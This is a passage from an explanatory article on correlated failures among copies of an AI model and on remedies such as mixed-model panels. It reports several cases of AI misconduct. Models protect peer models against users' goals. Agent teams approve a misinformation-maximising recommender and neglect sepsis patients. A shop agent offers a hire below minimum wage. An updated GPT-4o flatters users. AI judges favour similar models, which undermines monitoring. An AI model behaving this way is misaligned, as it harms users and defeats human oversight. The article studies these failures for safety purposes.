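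The direction depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", groups of QwQ and Phi-4 copies favoured "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama copies favoured "his". Yet single copies of the four models had nearly identical leanings on this pair.

Larger groups were more predictable. When choosing between "White" and "African", three copies of GPT-4o settled on "African" 60% of the time. This rose to 72% for ten copies, 98% for a hundred and practically 100% for a thousand. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 copies to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Size could also reverse a preference. Llama's preference for "straight", for example, reversed only in groups of six or more.

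In a small group, a few lucky matches can decide which word wins. In a large one, luck averages out. Flint and colleagues describe the limit of a very large group with the equation

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

Here x_k is the share of copies with memory k, and P_k(i, j) is the chance that a copy with memory i will have memory k after meeting a copy with memory j. The first term counts copies that lose memory k and the second counts copies that gain it. The equation has no randomness, so a group that starts with empty memories always reaches the same final state. For most models and word pairs, the group agrees on one particular word. The exceptions were large groups of Llama copies, which never settled on a word for two of the pairs.

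The naming game differs from the majority-force experiments, in which large groups often failed to agree. In those experiments, each copy saw everyone's choices, whereas a copy in the naming game learns only from its own encounters.

Flint and colleagues say that this bias is internal to the game and is not misalignment with human values. Neither word is a wrong answer, and the researchers take no position on which one a group should prefer. An overseer who tests single copies can find no bias, or a bias in the opposite direction from the group's. Reviewers drawn from the same group would be unlikely to notice the bias, since each has only been trying to match its partners.

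### Moral judgments in groups

Discussion can shift copies' moral judgments too. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models standard moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Copies rated the act's acceptability from 1 to 7, either alone or in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment.

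Groups rated directly harming one person to benefit several as more acceptable than single copies did. In these dilemmas, the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high for groups. All six models shifted this way, though GPT-4.1 did so clearly only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly when the harm was indirect, as when someone flips a switch that diverts a danger towards one person.

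Human groups make a similar shift, which one recent study attributes to greater attention to consequences. The cause seems to vary among models. Groups of GPT-4.1 copies became more willing to break a moral rule when doing so brought the best outcome, although that result was barely statistically significant. Groups of Llama 3.3 copies also became more favourable to some choices with worse outcomes, which a utilitarian would reject.

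The single copies did not get six rounds to reconsider, so longer deliberation may explain part of the difference. People disagree about whether the shift is an improvement. Either way, a hospital that approved a model after testing one copy's moral judgments could get different judgments from three copies that discuss their answers.

### Do copies favour one another?

Copies might also ignore problems in each other's work out of something like loyalty. Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient with their own recent work. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect another model, against the goals users had given them.

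The finding concerns other models in general, so it does not show that copies of one model have a special bond. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models may be imitating patterns in human writing, or may be generally averse to harming other agents. Either explanation would also apply to a team of different models.

Models don't usually identify with their copies. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) asked five models whether an identical deployment would be the model itself, and fewer than 1% of responses said yes. After training on text that defined "I" as something that can exist in many places at once, such as a set of weights, models recognised copies as themselves, treated any single copy as dispensable and preferred more copies to exist. The text expressed no such preferences, so a developer could produce them by accident.

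Copies of a model can work against each other when their instructions conflict. Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling any of them about the others. The copies generally assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and interfered with one another's work. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or without a settlement.

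### If the shared values are good

Uniform values are an advantage if they are the right ones. If each of a hundred officials independently has a 1% chance of agreeing to something corrupt, the chance that at least one agrees is 63%. If a hundred copies of a model all reliably refuse, someone who needs only one accomplice won't find one among them. The same advantage could apply to Anthropic's "many hands" request, under which Claude should refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power even if Anthropic itself asks.

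But the refusals have to be very reliable. If each copy gives in at random 1% of the time, a hundred attempts succeed as often with copies as with officials. A person who finds wording that persuades one copy can then try it on all the others.

Even if each copy has good values, a team of copies may also not act on them. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents running the same model. The teams wrote business proposals for ten scenarios based on American enforcement cases, and built two pieces of software. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 copies served the business goals better than a single copy did, but scored lower on ethics. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source gave those from teams an average ethics score of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those from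 single agents 0.72.

Copies with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not. The other copies ignored these concerns and then left the copies that raised them out of later emails. In a software task, one copy devised a news recommendation method that maximised misinformation. The copy that reviewed this method approved it without comment, despite having written a more balanced one itself.

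Shen and colleagues found that the ethics gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 on the proposals and on one software task, but did not change on the other software task. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, teams differed from single agents in only some scenarios.

### Why teams act less safely

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues investigated the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). Their software teams had one manager and eight programmers, all copies of the same Claude model. In one task, a team built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The team was told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000.

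No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis and the budget was enough to treat only 14. The researchers could therefore see which goal a team put first.

A single copy usually put more weight on catching sepsis than a team did. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Mythos Preview copies than for a single copy. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Models with a small gap on one task therefore did not always have a small gap on the other.

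The main explanation was diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Team members kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely to test the whole system, and so less likely to discover that it was missing sepsis cases. Those that did discover the problem were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

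Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read the transcripts and record whether any member had tested the whole system, found harm or tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team these three behaviours could explain. The table gives the results for the sepsis task across all five models.

| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught, compared with an ordinary team | Advantage left after accounting for the three behaviours |
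|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with a safety lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

These estimates are correlational, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. The evidence from the news task was also weaker. But the experiments with a safety lead support the same explanation, because they changed who was responsible and the results improved.

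The lead was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document hardly affected testing, but seems to have made each programmer more cautious. Either measure alone gave uneven results, but using both made teams behave almost like a single copy in nearly every case. The main exception was Opus 4.6 on the news task, where a gap of 8 points remained.

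Having copies review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help either. The group chat helped the two newest models somewhat on the sepsis task, but not consistently.

The study included only Claude models and no mixed teams, so it can't show whether shared weights made the problem worse. Dividing up the work could well have the same effect on a team of different models. The safety lead had the same weights as the programmers who let the problem pass, so the model already had the values needed to catch it and acted on them when given the lead's role.

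A lead can do this only if the model already has suitable values. Srinivasan and colleagues judged each measure by how close it brought the team's behaviour to that of a single copy. If a single copy had put the budget before the patients, a lead running the same model would probably have done so too.

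## Reports from systems in use

Researchers can only measure failures they have thought to test for. People who run teams of copies for real work come across others. A single report can prove that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Suppose a reviewing copy catches 990 out of 1,000 mistakes. Each of the ten misses may be reported, but nobody writes about the 990 catches, and often nobody counts them. A reader of the ten reports can't tell this reviewer from one that missed ten mistakes out of twenty.

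Most reports also lack a comparison group, such as a second team doing the same work with a different model, so it is hard to tell whether shared weights caused a failure or whether any team would have failed.

### A shopkeeper and its manager

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a Claude agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling things at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models and had better tools and a manager, another agent named Seymour Cash that ran on the same model.

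Seymour Cash, the manager, set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a chat channel the two agents shared. The manager's rules included a 50% minimum profit margin and a requirement that it approve all financial decisions. Anthropic hoped this would stop Claudius from handing out discounts and free items.

After the manager, Seymour Cash, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Claudius also asked permission to treat customers leniently in other ways, and Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of these requests but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of a sale, while a discount costs only part of it. The margin rule applied to prices but not to refunds, which may be why the leniency shifted from discounts to refunds. Anthropic suspects that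 the shop became profitable despite its manager.

Some of the customers probably deserved their refunds, so the approval rate is not a failure rate. A proposed onion deal is a clearer example. An engineer at Anthropic suggested fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Seymour Cash welcomed the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If the market price was higher by then, the shop would pay the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would. Neither agent identified a problem until another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts. Seymour Cash then cancelled the deal.

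Anthropic writes that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which it thinks makes sense because both ran on the same underlying model. This is plausible, but the onion contract is weak evidence for it. Many human shopkeepers have never heard of the Onion Futures Act, and a manager running on another company's model might have missed it too. The agents may have lacked the knowledge, or they may never have asked whether the contract was legal. A copy assigned only to check contracts against the law might have found the act.

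The leniency fits Anthropic's explanation better, because Claudius was already too generous before it had a manager. The manager therefore had no stricter standard to restore, unlike the safety leads in Srinivasan's software teams. However, Anthropic traces many of the shop's problems to training models to be helpful, which other companies also do, so a manager running on a different model might also have approved most of the requests.

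The manager may even have given Claudius a reason to be less careful. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee objected that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius replied that the manager would have had to approve the hire anyway.

The two agents, Claudius and Seymour Cash, also led each other off topic. Employees sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had chatted all night, congratulating each other in capital letters on "eternal transcendence". Neither brought the conversation back to the shop. Anthropic eventually solved this with firmer prompts.

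Procedures helped Claudius more than the manager did. Anthropic told Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product, instead of immediately quoting a low price and an optimistic date. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. The research tools and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost also helped. Unlike a second opinion from the same model, these changes gave Claudius facts that were not in its weights.

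A third agent, Clothius, designed and sold custom clothing and other merchandise, much of it at a decent profit. Anthropic partly credits the clear separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius did not have to catch Claudius's mistakes, so any weaknesses they shared mattered less.

Weeks with a loss became rare during the second phase, but Anthropic changed the models, tools, prompts and staffing over the same months, and employees had begun to tire of haggling. The results therefore don't show how much any single change contributed. The shop was still easy to exploit. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test it, and the newsroom's shop was bankrupt after three weeks, according to the reporter's article, which To Vima republished.

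### Sixteen agents and one bug

Copies that work side by side can waste effort by all doing the same thing, even when none of them makes a mistake. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an early 2026 project in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The copies had no leader, so each one claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder, and a copy that tried to claim the same task had to pick another. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from.

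A team of sixteen copies of one AI model got stuck when it tried to compile Linux. The core of the operating system either works as a whole or doesn't, so the copies had only one task and couldn't divide it. Every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the other copies' fixes, so the sixteen achieved no more than one would have.

Carlini broke the deadlock with GCC, a long-established compiler. A new test program compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the copies' compiler. If the result worked, the bug was not in the files the copies' compiler had handled. If it failed, the program could switch some of those files to GCC and try again to narrow down where the bug was. The copies could then look for different bugs in different files.

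Every copy found the bug and fixed it, so this was not a shared blind spot. Sixteen different models, or sixteen people, would have hit the same first bug if they had all started on the same indivisible task. GCC mattered both because it divided the work and because its output was known to be right.

The project did run into a limit that the copies shared. To start Linux on ordinary PCs, a compiler must produce a piece of 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The copies' version took up more than 60 kilobytes, and Carlini tried hard to fix this and other weaknesses without full success. No copy solved the problem in nearly 2,000 sessions, and the finished compiler calls on GCC for that step. This failure was easy to see because the code was over the size limit. A blind spot is more dangerous because the copies approve the faulty result.

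### Researchers with the same first idea

One field report has a comparison group. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 copies the open research problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct answers to learn from. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23.

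Each copy in one team started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing the weight given to different training examples. The other team got no suggestions. Copies in both teams ran their own experiments and could read each other's findings.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the team of copies with different starting points reached a score of 0.97 after five days. Copies without different starting points quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

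To measure how varied the ideas were, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort them into eleven families and calculated the entropy of the result at each stage,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of copies working on family i. If all nine copies work on the same family, H is 0. If six work on one and three on another, it is 0.92, and if each works on a different one, it is 3.17. In the team without suggestions, entropy soon collapsed as the copies crowded into a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. The suggestions largely prevented this.

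The copies could have converged because they shared weights or because they read each other's findings. When the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was also heavily skewed towards a few directions, including self-training, which points towards the weights. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not eliminate it.

The comparison used only one team of each kind and included no team of nine different models or nine people. Human researchers in the same field also often pursue the same idea. Still, giving the copies a vague hint took almost no effort and seems to have made them much more useful. Copies given more detailed instructions, which required a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, did worse than copies that could choose how to work.

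### The same mistake in many people's programs

Copies can also repeat a mistake when they work for people who have never met. In October 2026, security researchers disclosed two serious flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Within hours, people had published thousands of programs that supposedly showed how to use the flaws to break into a server.

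Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, objects that the programs meant to exploit the vulnerability did not work on a normal server. Most of those Taylor looked at worked only if the server already had another serious weakness, which let a visitor choose a file for the server to run. In some cases the test set-up added that weakness. Taylor found it strange that so many people had made the same odd error of judgment, and concluded that they had left the decision to Claude or another model, which had made the same choice each time.

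Part of this account is well supported. Two days later, Greig (2026) reported in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* that dozens of experts thought most of the published programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. One of them, from the security firm VulnCheck, called many of the programs "garbage and nonfunctional". Taylor's broader claim that no working attack existed was soon outdated. By October 28, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026), attackers had run their own code on researchers' decoy servers, though under favourable conditions.

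Taylor's explanation for the repeated mistake is a guess. The post, written ten hours after the disclosure, links to three of the programs but doesn't establish which model wrote each. The programmers may have copied from one another, as is common. The real attack was also hard, because servers normally shuffle their memory layout to hinder this kind of break-in, and anyone who failed at it may have been tempted by the same shortcut. To test the explanation, someone could ask several models for such a demonstration many times and count how often each weakens the server first.

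### When one update changes every copy

In the clearest case of copies going wrong together, the copies were not working as a team. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

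OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to several training changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

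The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, none of which measured sycophancy specifically. The small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because the other results were good. By Sunday, April 27, something was clearly wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

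Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" when one event makes many parts fail at once. A common cause changes the odds of an error for every copy at the same time. Errors can also coincide by chance. If two copies each miss 2% of faults at random and independently, they will occasionally miss the same one.

Suppose an update raises a copy's chance of approving a bad plan from 2% to 30%, with the same risk for every plan. The chance that three copies sampling separately all approve a bad plan then rises from 0.0008% to 2.7%. The update makes each copy 15 times as likely to fail, and makes all three more than 3,000 times as likely to fail together. If the faulty version runs for one week in a year, more than 98% of the year's triple failures will fall in that week. The same arithmetic applies to hard questions, which also account for a disproportionate share of joint failures.

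A model's past performance is a poor guide to its behaviour after an update, even if the company measured it carefully. Comparing copies with each other doesn't help, since they have all changed in the same way. Giving the old and new versions the same questions would reveal a change, if the questions test the behaviour that changed.

The GPT-4o case is better evidence of a common cause than the PHP programs are, because the sycophancy appeared with OpenAI's new version and the company reports more balanced behaviour since it restored the old one. A common cause can also be outside the weights. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful was in the program around the model, and it affected copies whose weights had not changed.

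A fault shared by all copies of a model can at least be fixed quickly. OpenAI could correct the flattery in hundreds of millions of people's conversations by replacing one model, which would be impossible with as many human advisers who had the same habit. The company has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence is testers' unease.

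## Tests of remedies: other models, personas and outside checks

When every copy of a model has the same fault, using a different model can help, but only if it makes different mistakes. Song's review experiment gave this remedy some support, since GPT-5.4 found more of the errors that Opus had missed than a second copy of Opus did. However, comparisons of hundreds of models show that their mistakes overlap a great deal.

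### How different other models are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one from the company Hugging Face, with 349 models, and Stanford University's Helm, with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. On Helm, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

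Models from the same company matched more often, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points. Accuracy made a bigger difference on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two average models. A company that picks the strongest models for its panel will therefore tend to pick models that make similar mistakes.

Some of this agreement has causes other than shared blind spots. A wrong answer may tempt any reader, which makes random choice a low baseline for agreement, and sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, in some cases because the test was flawed.

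Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰), but in the simulation about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably poor matches, but the 20 employers still gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

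Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy, since two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its final choice. It treats all questions as equally hard, so if two models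 agree because the same questions are easy or hard for both, it counts that agreement as similarity.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model only 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy.

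Kim and colleagues point out that a judge will mark a wrong answer as right whenever it would give the same wrong answer itself, so the judges' leniency need not have come from a preference for a familiar style. Choosing a judge from another company stops it from grading its own work, but it will still be lenient wherever the two models share an error.

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli measured how much independent judgment comes from combining well-known models. The panel had nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In two of the three datasets, the models read a pair of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the better of two explanations for a short story's events. One hundred people had answered each question,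 and their most common answer counted as correct.

The table gives the results for 1,000 questions from each dataset. Both effective numbers use Kish's formula.

| Dataset | Effective judges among the nine models | Effective judges among ten people | Nine models voting | Best single model | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.18 | 5.79 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
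| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 2.35 | 4.78 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (explanations) | 2.48 | 4.03 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, the majority vote of the nine judge models was barely more accurate than the best single model, and on the other two datasets it was less accurate. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly have helped. On MNLI, the first five were equivalent to 1.96 independent judges, and the average correlation between judges' errors (0.39) implies a limit of about 2.6, however many are added.

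Even when all nine judges gave the same answer on MNLI, it was wrong 9% of the time. Kohli calculates that the rate would have been about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

A model's company was a poor predictor of its mistakes. The average correlation between two models' errors was only 0.05 higher when they came from the same family. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel with only the best model from each family was equivalent to 1.93 independent judges, fewer than the full nine-model panel was equivalent to, because the best models tended to fail on the same questions.

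Kohli also tried weighting the votes, for example by each judge's accuracy. Even with access to the correct answers, the consistently effective methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and the one predicted for independent judges.

The panel looks more useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel's vote was 4.5 percentage points better than picking a judge at random. Finding the best judge requires questions with known answers, and the best judge on one dataset may not be the best on another.

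The human figures are somewhat biased in people's favor. Kohli simulated panels of ten by drawing answers at random from the 100 that people had given to each question. The majority of those 100 people also decided which answer was correct, so a mistake that most people made would count as a right answer, and a reading that most models preferred but most people rejected would count as a shared error. People probably were more varied than the models, but not necessarily by a factor of two.

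### Conflicting results on mixed teams

Findings on mixed teams seem to conflict. Yang, Qu and colleagues report in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) that two different agents can match sixteen identical ones. They tested three small models, from Alibaba, Meta and Mistral, on seven sets of questions. Sixteen copies of one model were right 65.3% of the time when they voted on answers. Two agents with different models and different personas (characters assigned in the prompt) were right 67.7% of the time. With different models but no personas, it took four agents to beat the sixteen copies.

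Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found a larger gain with stronger models. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each answered a problem once, without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer became the jury's answer. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the jury answered 70.0% of problems correctly, compared with 43.3% for the most common of 32 answers from Qwen alone. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for different models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families.

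AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to eight of them. In a larger test, Liu took twelve answers from Qwen to each of 674 olympiad problems and compared ways of choosing among them. Qwen's most common answer was right 65.4% of the time, and the jury's choice 72.6%. Both methods chose from the same answers, so the jury must have been better at choosing. Its members could have been more skilled, but when Liu compared panels of equally accurate members on AIME 2024, different models still beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points.

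Other researchers found little or no benefit from mixing models. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) had three different small models debate questions under three sets of rules, with text alone and with images. They compared these mixed teams with teams of copies of a single model. Of the mixed teams' six average scores, four fell between those of the worst and best same-model teams, one equalled the best, and one beat it.

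Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried ten-member teams with five copies of each of two models. These mixed teams did worse than teams made up only of the better model in six of eight comparisons. When Qwen and Llama debated mathematics, they were right 33.7% of the time, less often than a team of copies of either model.

In the largest comparison, *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (September 2026), Ferreira, Liu and Zheng built 80 teams of three different models from a pool of small open models and gave each team mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense questions. The teams debated for three rounds, producing nine answers per question. For comparison, each model also answered separately three times, and a program took the most common of those nine answers. Debate was right 88.4% of the time and the vote 89.4%.

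The table sets these comparisons side by side.

| Study | Mixed team | Compared with | Did the mixed team discuss? | Result for the mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 2 agents with different models and personas | 16 copies, averaged over three models | Tested both ways | About 2 points better |
| Liu | 4 models, one answer each | 32 answers from one model | No | 27 points better on AIME 2024 |
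| Kohli | 9 models, one verdict each | The best single model | No | From 0.2 points better to 6.5 worse |
| *M3MAD-Bench* | 3 models | 3 copies of the best model | Yes | Worse in 4 of 6 averages |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | 5 copies each of 2 models | 10 copies of the better model | In debate only | Worse in 6 of 8 comparisons |
| Ferreira and colleagues | 3 models in debate | A vote among the same 3 models | Yes | 1 point worse |

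### What explains the conflict

Much of the disagreement over whether mixed teams do better comes from the choice of baseline. Suppose copies of three models score 60%, 70% and 80% in separate teams, and a mixed team scores 75%. The mixed team is 5 points above the average of the three and 5 points below the best. Yang and colleagues compared mixed teams with the average, while Kohli, *M3MAD-Bench*, and Bertalanič and Fortuna compared them with the best.

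A company that knows which model is best for a task may do better to run only that one. If it doesn't know, using a mixed team can reduce the risk of relying on a weak model. In *M3MAD-Bench*, the same-model teams in one kind of debate about images scored anywhere from 29.3% to 62.6%, and the mixed team scored 61.9%.

The strength of the members also matters. Ferreira's teams became steadily more accurate as their members got stronger, from 75.6% for three weak models to 93.7% for three strong ones. After controlling for ability, the researchers found no extra benefit from including more model families. Liu concedes that a jury does not beat its strongest member when the members are very unequal. The mixed teams in Hanabi were a partial exception, since their members were weaker than Opus but jointly misread fewer teammates than copies of Opus did.

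Mixing models can look better than it is when the mixture uses more compute. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that debates mixing GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B did better than single models. *PACE* (2026) points out that they compared the debates with a single answer from each model rather than a vote among several, so some of the gain could have come from the extra attempts. In one of the four forms of debate they tried, the mixture also did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone. Extra compute can't explain Liu's result, because the jury used four answers and the single model used 32.

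Much of the poor results from mixing models can be attributed to discussion. Ferreira's debating teams lost to votes by the same models, which is evidence against debate, not against mixing. Mixing clearly helped when the models voted. In the 19 cases where a debating team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least 10 points, the debating teams gained an average of 13.5 points over that member, and votes by the same models gained 16.4.

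Debate between different models corrected some errors. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. But almost all the improvement came from the first exchange of answers, and voting did at least as well with less than a third of the tokens.

Whether mixing models helps also depends on how the final answer is chosen. Suppose two copies of one model write plans worth 75 points each, while two different models write plans worth 90 and 50. Choosing at random from the mixed pair gives an average of 70, less than the copies score, but a judge who always picks the better plan gets 90. A judge who recognizes the better plan a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses averages 75, the same as the copies. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) describes this threshold with a similar theoretical model and argues that it reconciles the findings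 for and against diversity. The judge's skill hardly matters with copies, because their plans are of similar quality.

In mathematics, an ordinary vote works well as a judge because wrong answers usually differ. Liu expresses the chance that all M models agree on one wrong answer as

sᴹ × E[pᴹ],

where p is the chance that a model gets a problem wrong and s is the chance that a model in error gives the most popular wrong answer. Suppose four models all fail on 10% of problems. If s is 0.5, they agree on a wrong answer on only 0.6% of problems, but if s is 0.9, they do so on 6.6%. Liu calls this the shared-error floor, because no vote can get below it.

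The measured floor was zero on AIME, 0.4% on a broader set of mathematics problems, 3% on graduate science and 14% on a general knowledge test with up to ten options per question. On the science test, all four models sometimes followed the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required another. A unanimous jury was right 99.5% of the time on the broader mathematics set but only 70% on the general knowledge test.

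A company can also choose models whose mistakes differ. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) tests candidate models in advance, then selects teams based on both their ability and how little their errors overlap. These teams consistently beat teams chosen for ability alone.

Mixing existing models adds only a little independence. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimated how many independent judges an unlimited number of debating agents would be equivalent to, using the same logic as Kish's formula. Mixing models raised the number from 1.2 to 1.9 on hard general knowledge questions, from 1.7 to 2.9 on hard arithmetic and from 1.2 to 1.8 on graduate science.

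### Personas, prompts and temperature

Making copies of one model behave differently is cheaper than paying for several models. A common method is to give each copy a persona, such as "meticulous analyst".

Ferreira and colleagues tested personas on 23 models. They wrote 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and chose for each model the three whose internal representations differed most. Three copies of the model then debated a question using these personas. Compared with three copies without personas, the personas lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 points on school mathematics and common-sense questions.

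When Ferreira and colleagues chose the three most similar personas instead, accuracy fell further, by 4.3 points in mathematics and 7.3 on common-sense questions, so too much variety was not the problem. Playing any character seems to make a small model less accurate, and giving the copies different characters recovers part of the loss. Stronger models lost less, so the loss may be small or absent in the models that companies now use for serious work.

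In Yang's experiments, giving copies different personas raised their best result only from 65.5% to 66.0%, but adding personas to a mixed team raised its best result from 71.5% to 76.9%. Yang's personas were experts, such as a mathematician and a careful logician, and may suit test questions better than Ferreira's odder characters. Neither study tested whether a persona lets a copy catch a fault in the model's blind spot.

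Varying the temperature across samples helps even less. Ferreira and colleagues compared votes among samples that all used the same temperature with votes among samples whose temperatures ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. The difference was less than half a point at every budget and could have been due to chance.

Kohli rewrote the prompt, reversed the order of the possible answers and raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5. The nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.15 to 2.18 independent judges on MNLI. Asking for written reasoning before the verdict made their errors more alike, and the figure fell to 1.94. Kohli applied each change to all nine judges, so the results show that the correlation didn't depend on one particular prompt. The experiment didn't test whether giving different judges different prompts would help.

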